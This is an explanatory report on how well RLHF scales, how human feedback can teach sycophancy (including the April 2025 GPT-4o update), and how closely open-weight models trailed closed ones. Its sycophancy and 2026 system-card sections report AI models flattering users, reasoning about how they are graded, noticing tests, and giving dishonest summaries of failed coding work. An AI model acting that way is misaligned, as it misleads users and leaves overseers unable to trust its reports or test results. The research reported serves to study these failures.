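RLHF can stop being worth scaling up long before it does harm. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models at sizes of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. With the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, RLHF improved the smallest language model's average on reasoning tests by 4.4 per cent and the largest one's by only 1.9 per cent. When they trained on over 200,000 requests, the reward kept rising, but results in mathematics and coding improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

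A larger reward model helped with reasoning, but the smaller one did better on a test of general helpfulness. Hou and colleagues suspected that the larger model had learned the noise in people's preferences. They concluded that RLHF does not scale as well as pre-training.

The fall from 4.4 to 1.9 per cent may reflect the smaller room for improvement in better models, rather than a reward model's inability to judge them. Gao and colleagues had found that a larger language model gained less from the same reward model, yet started to get worse at about the same point. The reward models also learned from mathematics and coding answers labelled right or wrong, so the result did not test human feedback alone.

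More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's type of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons. They derived and then confirmed a simple rule:

gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

The largest possible gain grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the largest possible gain by only 41 per cent. Doubling the gain would take a trillion comparisons. Under this rule, the KL divergence that the developer allows should grow in line with log M, because optimising further mostly exploits the reward model's mistakes.

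Giving the language model more requests to practise on can even make it perform worse. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that overall performance got noticeably worse when researchers raised the share of newly collected requests they used from 10 per cent to 20 and then 50 per cent. They attributed this to a shortage of good requests.

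These diminishing returns help explain why the large growth in post-training went to problems that a program can check. Developers can get most of the benefit of human feedback early and cheaply, so the diminishing returns are not evidence that it stopped working.

### Does human feedback teach flattery?

For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could reduce Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27 per cent. GPT-4 was the hardest of the five to sway in the second test.

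To find out whether human preferences were responsible for sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons by 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or well written. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But people also preferred truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chances of being preferred by more than about 6 per cent. When the researchers optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

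*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explained that the same training can have both effects because it amplifies whatever preference the reward model has learned. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake 20 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. With the penalty λ set to 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.7, which raises it to 40 per cent. If the developer halves the penalty, agreement rises to 65 per cent. If the reward model instead scores correction one point higher, agreement falls to 8 per cent under the original penalty.

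They then measured how often reward models favour agreement over correction. For each question that contained a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others, as predicted. The reward models favoured correction on most questions, which is better than the warning implied, but they still rewarded agreement with a mistake on many.

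Human preferences for agreement also depend on who is asked and how. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguished deserved agreement from agreement with a mistake, using an AI grader that matched human labels about 92 per cent of the time. In Anthropic's data, people chose the more agreeable answer 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection of judgements from people in five countries.

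Much of the preference for agreement appeared when the user was right. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, preferences in Chatbot Arena favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment went against it by 2.3 points. So human feedback can teach models to flatter, but developers can partly control this through their choice of raters and questions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

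OpenAI gave the clearest public demonstration by accident. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback". The company gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

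The testing failed for a similar reason. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy when deciding whether to release a model, and the results of its other tests looked fine. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it. Casper and colleagues had described this weakness two years earlier. If developers use human approval both to train a model and to evaluate it, the evaluation is likely to miss faults that the training introduced.

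OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and outsiders could not check how much each change contributed. Still, the episode is strong evidence that training on human approval can make a widely used model behave worse. It is weaker evidence that human feedback is bound to fail, because the previous version of GPT-4o had also been through post-training with several reward signals and behaved better. OpenAI could fix the immediate problem by restoring that version.

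### Written principles and AI judges

Developers can avoid some of the weaknesses of human raters by having another model do the rating. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Anthropic published an influential version, constitutional AI, in December 2022. People write a list of principles, and a model uses them to criticise and revise answers and to choose between pairs. Developers then train the reward model on those choices in the usual way. Using an AI judge is cheap and avoids rater fatigue, and its written instructions are easier to inspect than the habits of thousands of raters.

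Since then, written rules have become a normal part of training. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says that when it chooses rewards it considers, among other things, whether answers follow its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. R1's helpfulness training also relied on AI ratings.

AI judges can also reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for admirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that might lead an AI judge to favour agreement. They trained versions of a small Llama model using judges told either to emphasise those values or to play them down. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher with the judges that emphasised them. The researchers had chosen the values for their likely effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered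 it, so the result shows a possible problem more than a typical one.

Some flattery has causes other than training rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points across 14 models. Replacing human raters would not remove that effect.

### What developers reported in 2026

In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. Overly discouraging or moralising replies had become slightly more common, which suggests that some of the improvement came from overcorrecting. The model was also much more likely to remark that it was being tested. Anthropic had seen only modest effects of this on behaviour, but it makes good test results somewhat less reassuring.

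Some of the concern has moved from models pleasing people to models pleasing the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. Digital Applied (2026) reported similar findings from the system card for Anthropic's Fable 5. In coding environments where cheating the grader was a high risk, about 24 per cent of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded. Digital Applied also reported that Fable 5 was more honest than Sonnet 4.6 when asked to summarise a coding session with failed tests and unfinished features. Fable 5 gave a dishonest summary less than 5 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for Sonnet 4.6.

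Gao and colleagues warned that their formula might stop holding once models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which their own models were too weak to do. The coding episodes are an early sign of that ability. Coding graders are often programs, so the risk is not limited to human feedback.

Developers still use human preferences. In May 2025, OpenAI still considered whether users like an answer, among other things, and the Meta researchers who studied flattery in October 2026 recommended collecting preference data in better ways, with more representative raters. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues described learning from user preferences as typical of post-training. Leading developers rarely publish how much weight they give to people, AI judges and automatic checks, so the share of feedback that still comes from people is unknown.

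### Scoring the warnings

| Claim | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising a reward model too hard makes answers worse | Gao and colleagues | Right |
| RLHF can amplify flattery, which gets worse as models grow | Perez and colleagues | Partly right |
| Some flaws need a method other than RLHF | Casper and colleagues | Too vague to score |
| People cannot reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves | OpenAI | Not yet due |

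The warning about over-optimisation was right, and developers still design their training around it. DeepSeek, for example, used preference-based rewards only briefly when training R1. The experiments behind the warning also showed how to get a useful gain from RLHF and stop in time, so the warning was not a prediction that RLHF would collapse.

Perez and colleagues were right that RLHF can make flattery worse, and the GPT-4o update, which reached hundreds of millions of users, confirmed this. Their finding that larger models flatter more has not held up as a general rule. Sonnet 5 is newer and stronger than Sonnet 4.6 but flatters less, probably because Anthropic measured the problem and trained against it. Perez and colleagues were describing the models of 2022, whose developers had made much less effort to prevent flattery.

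Almost any improvement is compatible with the claim that some flaws are fundamental, because the claim has no deadline and a developer who adds AI judges or automatic checks has partly moved away from RLHF. None of the four problems listed earlier has gone away. OpenAI came close to conceding one of them after the GPT-4o update, when it wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that "a single default can't capture every preference" of 500 million weekly users. The survey's practical advice to combine RLHF with other safety measures was sound, and developers have broadly followed it.

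The optimists were right that RLHF made models much more useful, and people did find answers to everyday requests easier to judge than to write. But the GPT-4o update showed that people can easily judge a single answer and still miss how a model's behaviour affects them over weeks.

OpenAI's claim about superintelligence is hard to test. Models already do better than most people in some fields, such as mathematics, but developers can often check that work with programs, so success there is weak evidence about human judgement. A fair test would need a system far more capable than its supervisors, doing work that only human judgement could assess. OpenAI set a deadline of July 2027 for solving the problem, but it disbanded the team working on it in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders left.

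## How closely did open-weight models follow closed ones?

People in 2023 disagreed about whether a few companies could keep capable models to themselves. A Google engineer predicted in a memo leaked that spring that freely available models would soon overtake Google's. By December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one. Open models have surpassed every closed model from 2023, but at any given time the best open model has almost always trailed the best closed one. The open models that came closest were much larger and more expensive than those the engineer had in mind.

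### "We have no moat"

*Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) reproduces the memo, which an anonymous person had shared on a public Discord server. A moat, in business, is an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. Patel and Ahmad checked that the memo was genuine before publishing it, though they disagreed with it. Bloomberg identified its author as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, who was giving his own opinion and not the company's.

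Sernau argued that open-source developers had got ahead of Google and OpenAI while the two companies were watching each other. People were running language models on phones and adapting them on laptops in an evening. Google's models still had "a slight edge" in quality, but he thought the gap was closing "astonishingly quickly".

His timeline covers seven weeks. Meta announced LLaMA, which had only been pre-trained, on 24 February 2023, and by 3 March someone had leaked the weights. On 13 March researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions, and a programmer published code that could do similar training in hours on one gaming graphics card. Later that month a group from several universities released Vicuna, which cost $300 to train. In April researchers at Berkeley reported that more than half the time, users either preferred their model, Koala, to ChatGPT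 or had no preference. On 15 April the Open Assistant project released a model that users preferred almost as often as ChatGPT (48.3 per cent to 51.7 per cent).

Sernau concluded from this that Google "should not expect to be able to catch up". He wrote that open-source models "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI's unless OpenAI changed its stance on openness. He made a separate business prediction that customers would stop paying for restricted models.

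Much of the argument rested on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method of fine-tuning, or training a finished model further. A model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning of a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns adjusts all 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves that table unchanged and trains two thin ones, say 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Multiplying these gives a full-sized table of corrections to add to the original. Together, the thin tables hold only 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as the original.

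Sernau wrote that such an update cost about $100 for the most popular model sizes. People could also stack updates, such as one for dialogue on top of one for following instructions. He inferred that many quick improvements to small models would eventually beat an expensive giant model that improved slowly. This was the weakest step in the memo, because a stack of updates still depends on what the original model learned in pre-training, and open-source developers had LLaMA to work on only because Meta had paid to train it.

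### Did the copies match the original?

Sernau's evidence about quality came mostly from people or models comparing answers. Vicuna's developers trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, then asked GPT-4 to mark answers to 80 questions. Vicuna got more than 90 per cent of ChatGPT's marks. Many people repeated this as "90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality", which is a different claim, since a fluent answer with a factual error may lose only a mark or two. Sernau called the method "suspect" but still listed Vicuna as having reached "parity" with Google's chatbot, Bard.

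Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge that July that he had not read the memo in detail but disagreed with its conclusions. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (May 2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley had already tested one of the memo's main assumptions. They trained open models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers.

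Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On standard tests, including tests of factual knowledge and coding, the copies closed little or none of the gap between the original open model and ChatGPT, except on the kinds of task common in their training examples. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers barely helped, but starting from a larger model helped a great deal. The copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the crowd workers often missed their errors. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should build better pre-trained models instead of imitating closed ones.

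Meta's next release supports them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared older models on four tests that had mattered in 2023, setting the best score of the period to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the kind of model that ran the free version of ChatGPT, averaged 75.7. The largest Llama 2 model, which Meta released two months after the memo leaked, averaged 39.9. Although it was much larger than Vicuna, it was far from "indistinguishable from ChatGPT", as Sernau had described the best open models.

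### From GPT-4's level to Kimi K3

Developers of open-weight models took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, because its score of 125 was too close to GPT-4's to tell the two apart. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained from scratch at great expense and released in July 2024, scored 128.

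OpenAI moved ahead again that September with o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models. DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Cloutier and colleagues put R1 12.1 points behind at the start of this period, compared with 35.8 for Llama 2 in 2023. DeepSeek's revised version of R1 closed the rest of the gap in May, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

Two Chinese releases in the summer of 2026 came closer still. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it might rival the best American systems. At first, customers could use it only through Moonshot's service. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that the company published the weights on 27 July, under a licence that lets people modify the model and run it themselves. Kimi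 K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many as Vicuna.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), compares the model with the leading closed models of the time.

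| Test | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.2 | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 66.9 | 67.5 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| CyberGym (finding security flaws) | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 62.5 | 59.8 | 63.9 | 64.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work; a rating) | 1769 | 1682 | 1743 | 1730 |

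The differences are small, and GLM-5.3 leads on two of these tests. However, most outside measurements put open models several months behind closed ones. The card's scores alone suggest that open models had caught up, but Z.ai chose the tests and ran many of them itself.

### How to measure a lag

An open model's lag at release is the time between the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score and the day the open model's weights became public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model at that level, 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

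| Open model | Weights public | Closed models first reached its score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | May 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | September 2024 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | April 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | September 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | June 2026 | 175 days |

Amazon Ergo was the strongest American open model in December, and it was about three months behind the Chinese leader.

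Measuring the lag on the day an open model is released captures it at its smallest. If open developers released a new leader every 90 days, each 64 days behind, the lag would climb from 64 to 154 days before each new release and would average 109. The lag also depends on which date counts as the release. Kimi K3 launched on 16 July, but nobody outside Moonshot could download it until the 27th. Using the launch date would make its lag 84 days instead of 95.

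The score gap differs from the lag because it compares the best open and closed models on the same day. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points more than the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. When a company releases a much stronger closed model, the score gap jumps that day but the lag does not change. If nobody then releases anything for three months, the lag grows by three months and the score gap stays the same.

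An analyst who knows how fast closed models improve can convert open models' lag in months into a gap in capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) does this for the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Closed models doubled that length every 5.5 months, and open models were about 4.4 months behind, so closed models could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long at any given time.

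The measured lag can depend as much on the choice of test as on the choice of model. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out. Epoch AI rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, because the difference in their scores was within the margin of error. Measured against GPT-4, it would have been 16 months behind. Similarly, R1 matched o1-preview's score after 130 days by Raschka's measure, but DeepSeek took about twice as long on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose.

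### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it estimated an average lag of three months, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Much of the difference must come from the method, because the second estimate is an average over the whole period since January 2023, including the months in which the first had found a lag of a year. The newer analysis used Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores and counted an open model as having caught up whenever its difference from the closed model was not statistically significant.

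The next estimate, in May 2026, was an average lag of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as a match if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This standard is generous to open models, and the average lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's main score to be higher. The increase from three months to four is too small to show that open models were falling behind.

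Open models trail by more in some skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, tested two of them on 70 short hacking problems and in simulated company networks. One network required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as a closed model from February on the short problems and one from the previous November in the networks. This gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for the open models of 2025. AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than problems. It also had not tried to get the best possible performance out of the open models.

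CAISI, the American government's counterpart, judged the same model more harshly. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic and OpenAI had made unusually large advances in April, which a model several months behind would not have matched.

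In October, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on an index of cyber benchmarks. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the model matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Open models were also about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test based on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

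AISI described the lag in hacking skills as time for defenders to prepare, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. A model that is only slightly behind can still be a very capable tool for attackers. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks for about $1,000 each from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

### Is the lag shrinking?

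Stanford University's AI Index, an annual review of the field, compares models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, which are based on users' votes. The best closed model led the best open one by 8.0 per cent in January 2024 and by 1.7 per cent in February 2025, but the lead then widened again. At ratings of about 1,300 points, an 8 per cent lead means winning roughly 65 per cent of votes, and a 1.7 per cent lead means winning 53 per cent. These votes measure what people like, so they share the weakness that Gudibande and colleagues found in crowd ratings.

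Cloutier and colleagues saw a repeating cycle in which a closed developer finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, then others work out the method and close the gap. After GPT-3.5 Turbo, open developers took until July 2024 to close the gap, and after o1-preview they took eight and a half months. The third cycle began in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, which was unusually good at working on its own as a coding agent, and Kimi K2.6 passed its score 4.8 months later. They concluded that the time needed to catch up halves with each cycle.

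Three cycles are weak evidence for a law, especially as the analysts chose the starting models afterwards. GPT-5.2 had scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and open developers took six months to pass it. Cloutier and colleagues made a good case for changing the tests between periods, since old ones become too easy to separate good models, but each change also gives analysts a chance to influence the result.

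Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, showed that a trend in the lag between open-weight and closed models can easily mislead. In June, Dborin fitted a line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin then did the same for 18 separate benchmarks and found an average lag of just under five months, with almost no trend. Coding accounted for much of the improvement in the index. On 3 December, Raschka happened to measure a lag of 93 days on another index from the same company.

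Mozilla's figures on task length allow a similar extrapolation. The length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. Mozilla promotes open-source software, but its estimate of the current lag is close to Epoch AI's.

Together, the estimates suggest that the general lag fell after 2023 and has mostly been two to six months since early 2025. They don't establish that it is still falling.

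### Unreleased models and tuned benchmarks

All these measurements start from the day a closed model became available, but its developer had it earlier. OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model. Cloutier and colleagues assumed that Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Fable 5's release. Amazon Ergo reached Fable 5's score 175 days after that release, which on that assumption was 289 days after Anthropic had a model at that level. Amazon presumably also had Ergo for some time before releasing it, so the true difference would be smaller than 289 days.

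Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an August 2026 essay on how Chinese developers keep up, treats closed developers' delay in releasing finished models as probably the largest single reason for the small gap. Z.ai probably releases a model within days, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and it can use the extra time to improve its scores. If so, closed developers' internal lead is larger than the public lag suggests. The fall in the lag may still be real, because closed developers were already holding back finished models in 2022, and the delay was longer for GPT-4 than for Fable 5.

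Benchmark tuning also makes open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Developers can train on tasks that resemble a public test, which raises the score more than the model's ability. Epoch AI noted that open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers have not seen. Interconnects considers GLM-5.3's scores genuine but thinks Z.ai probably cares slightly more than its American rivals about public benchmarks, which directly affect its share price. It also expects GLM-5.3 to be good at a narrower range of tasks. The model works only with text, for example, while Z.ai's larger competitors have to serve customers with many different needs.

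A single test can hide a real difference between models. GLM-5.3 scored higher than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, yet it was more than half a year behind on Epoch AI's wider cyber index. CyberGym tests the ability to find flaws, which is only part of an attack, and the leading models' scores were within a few points of each other, so the test could hardly separate them. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they preferred Fable 5 for their own daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better software around it.

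### How much do open developers copy?

A popular explanation for the short lag is distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. If open developers depended on it, they could follow the leaders closely but would struggle to pass them, which is roughly what has happened. Gudibande and colleagues showed that copying could not make up for a weak pre-trained model, but open developers had strong ones by 2025, so the finding does not rule out this explanation for current models. DeepSeek's small distilled models learned much of R1's skill at mathematics from its answers, which is evidence that distillation can work very well when the pre-trained model is strong.

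Interconnects disagrees that distillation is the main cause. GLM-5.3 uses the same pre-trained model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributed the whole improvement to longer post-training, with more practice environments, more varied tasks and more computing power. A developer cannot obtain those environments, or the software to run them at scale, by copying another model's answers. Chinese developers may be buying many of the environments American companies use, though Interconnects is uncertain how large that trade is.

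This explanation comes partly from Z.ai itself, which would have good reason not to mention copying a rival. The size of the improvement still supports it. GLM-5.3 scored 66.9 on DeepSWE, compared with 46.2 for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better evidence because the company published its method, which trained the model without worked examples of reasoning. However, the pre-training text did contain some answers from OpenAI's models. Copying probably shortens the lag, but open developers can evidently make large advances without relying on it.

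If distillation mattered most, the lag should have grown much longer when closed developers hid their models' reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from the start, but DeepSeek still matched o1-preview within months on one index and within a year on every measure above. However, Interconnects mentions a recent paper on simple ways to extract hidden reasoning, so hiding it may not have been effective.

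### Catching up, overtaking and staying far behind

The prediction that open models would catch up with "the best closed models" was partly right. They reached GPT-4's level in 14 to 16 months and have since matched successive leading closed models, usually within half a year. But on Epoch AI's index, they were level with the best closed model of the time only briefly, between the releases of Llama 3.1 and o1-mini in the summer of 2024. Sernau was right that the gap would shrink, though he badly underestimated how large it was in 2023.

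Sernau's prediction that open models would overtake closed ones was wrong. He set no deadline beyond "eventually", but he also wrote in the present tense that open developers were "lapping us", and most readers in 2023 would have expected this to happen within a year or two. More than three years later, closed models still lead on every broad measure described here. His forecast was conditional on OpenAI keeping its models closed, and in August 2025 the company released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. That was a small change of stance, since GPT-5, which OpenAI released the same week and kept closed, scored nine ECI points higher.

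People who expected secrecy and high costs to keep open models far behind were also wrong. GPT-4 did keep a lead of a year or more, which would count as far ahead, but the general lag has been much shorter since R1. Open models trail by six or seven months in hacking skills. That gap is more meaningful because a few months can matter a great deal to defenders, but most people still wouldn't call it far behind.

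Sernau's forecast held up better than his explanation of how it would happen. He thought giant models were slowing Google down and that individuals improving small ones would win. But the open models that caught up were also giant, and well-funded companies trained them from scratch. He was right that developers can gain a lot by improving an existing model instead of starting again, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 and Cursor did with Moonshot's model, but both companies spent vastly more than $100 doing so.

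The supply of open models therefore depends on companies' willingness to give them away. Meta, whose leaked model started the episode, withheld the weights of its Muse Spark model in April 2026.

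## Did the leading companies keep an advantage?

The developers that followed the leaders most closely earned far less money. In September 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year and OpenAI's at about $40 billion. Six leading Chinese developers, several of which give away strong models, together earned about a tenth as much as those two. Two well-known forecasts from April 2023 do not fit this outcome. Luke Sernau argued in a memo that free models would leave Google and OpenAI with little to sell, while Anthropic told investors that the leaders would soon be impossible to catch.

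### Nothing to defend, or impossible to catch

In the text that Patel and Ahmad published, Sernau asked who would pay for a restricted Google product if a free one was just as good. He did not think secrecy could protect Google, because its researchers kept leaving for other companies and outsiders could now afford to do similar research. He cited image generation as a precedent. Anyone could download the Stable Diffusion model, so people built products and marketplaces around it, and he wrote that OpenAI's closed Dall-E was becoming "increasingly irrelevant". The same would happen with language models only if free ones were good enough for most paid work and cheap to run, and if customers cared about little besides quality and cost.

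Anthropic's document was a pitch deck for a plan to raise up to $5 billion in two years and enter more than a dozen industries, according to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. In passages that TechCrunch quoted, Anthropic wrote that its planned models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that it believed the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

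The reasoning was probably that a company could earn money from a model that does valuable work, spend it on computing power to train a better model, and repeat the cycle. The leaders would become impossible to catch only if they gained from each cycle faster than rivals could copy them. Anthropic also had an obvious reason to tell investors that early money would buy a permanent lead.

### Revenue, computing and prices

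Epoch AI compared the companies' revenue in an October 2026 report. 张 summarised the report for Chinese readers in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Company | Annualised revenue, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
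| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The smaller figures are rough. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives an estimate for DeepSeek that is half as large, and the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba leave out some of their AI income. But even if the Chinese total were twice as large, it would be about a fifth of what the two American companies earned. Some of the followers are growing quickly. Z.ai's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

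The leaders have put their revenue and their investors' money into computing, as the loop requires. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Chinese developers are short of both chips and money. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* projects that Chinese companies will invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, which is double the 2025 figure but about 17 per cent of the roughly $800 billion going into American data centres.

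The price of the same level of ability has fallen sharply. On FrontierMath, for example, the cost of reaching the same score fell by about two-thirds in eight months. Chinese developers' prices have fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023, according to 虎嗅网's *大模型的钱都被谁赚走了？* (2026). The leaders avoided much of this decline by selling abilities that nobody else had yet. 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026), citing Rhodium's research, reports that most leading Chinese models complete a standard task for $0.04 to $0.50, while the strongest Claude model costs $2 to $4. Open developers can sometimes charge for quality too. Z.ai doubled its prices in the first half of 2026, and use of its service still rose fortyfold.

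### Most of the tokens, little of the money

The best monthly data on what customers choose come from Vercel, an American company whose AI Gateway passes requests from other companies' software to many models. The table combines data from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) with the August figures from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

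| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

In October heise online (2026) reported that the share of tokens had passed 70 per cent for the first time. The August figures imply that customers paid nearly eight times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. In July Anthropic alone accounted for 65 per cent of the spending and 30 per cent of the tokens. Total spending rose by 37 per cent that month, so the closed developers' income through the gateway grew by more than a quarter even though their share fell.

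Google's experience came closest to the memo's prediction. Google's share of the gateway's tokens fell from nearly 40 per cent in April to 11 per cent in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1 per cent to a quarter. Much of the work that moved was for personal assistants, where a cheap model is often good enough.

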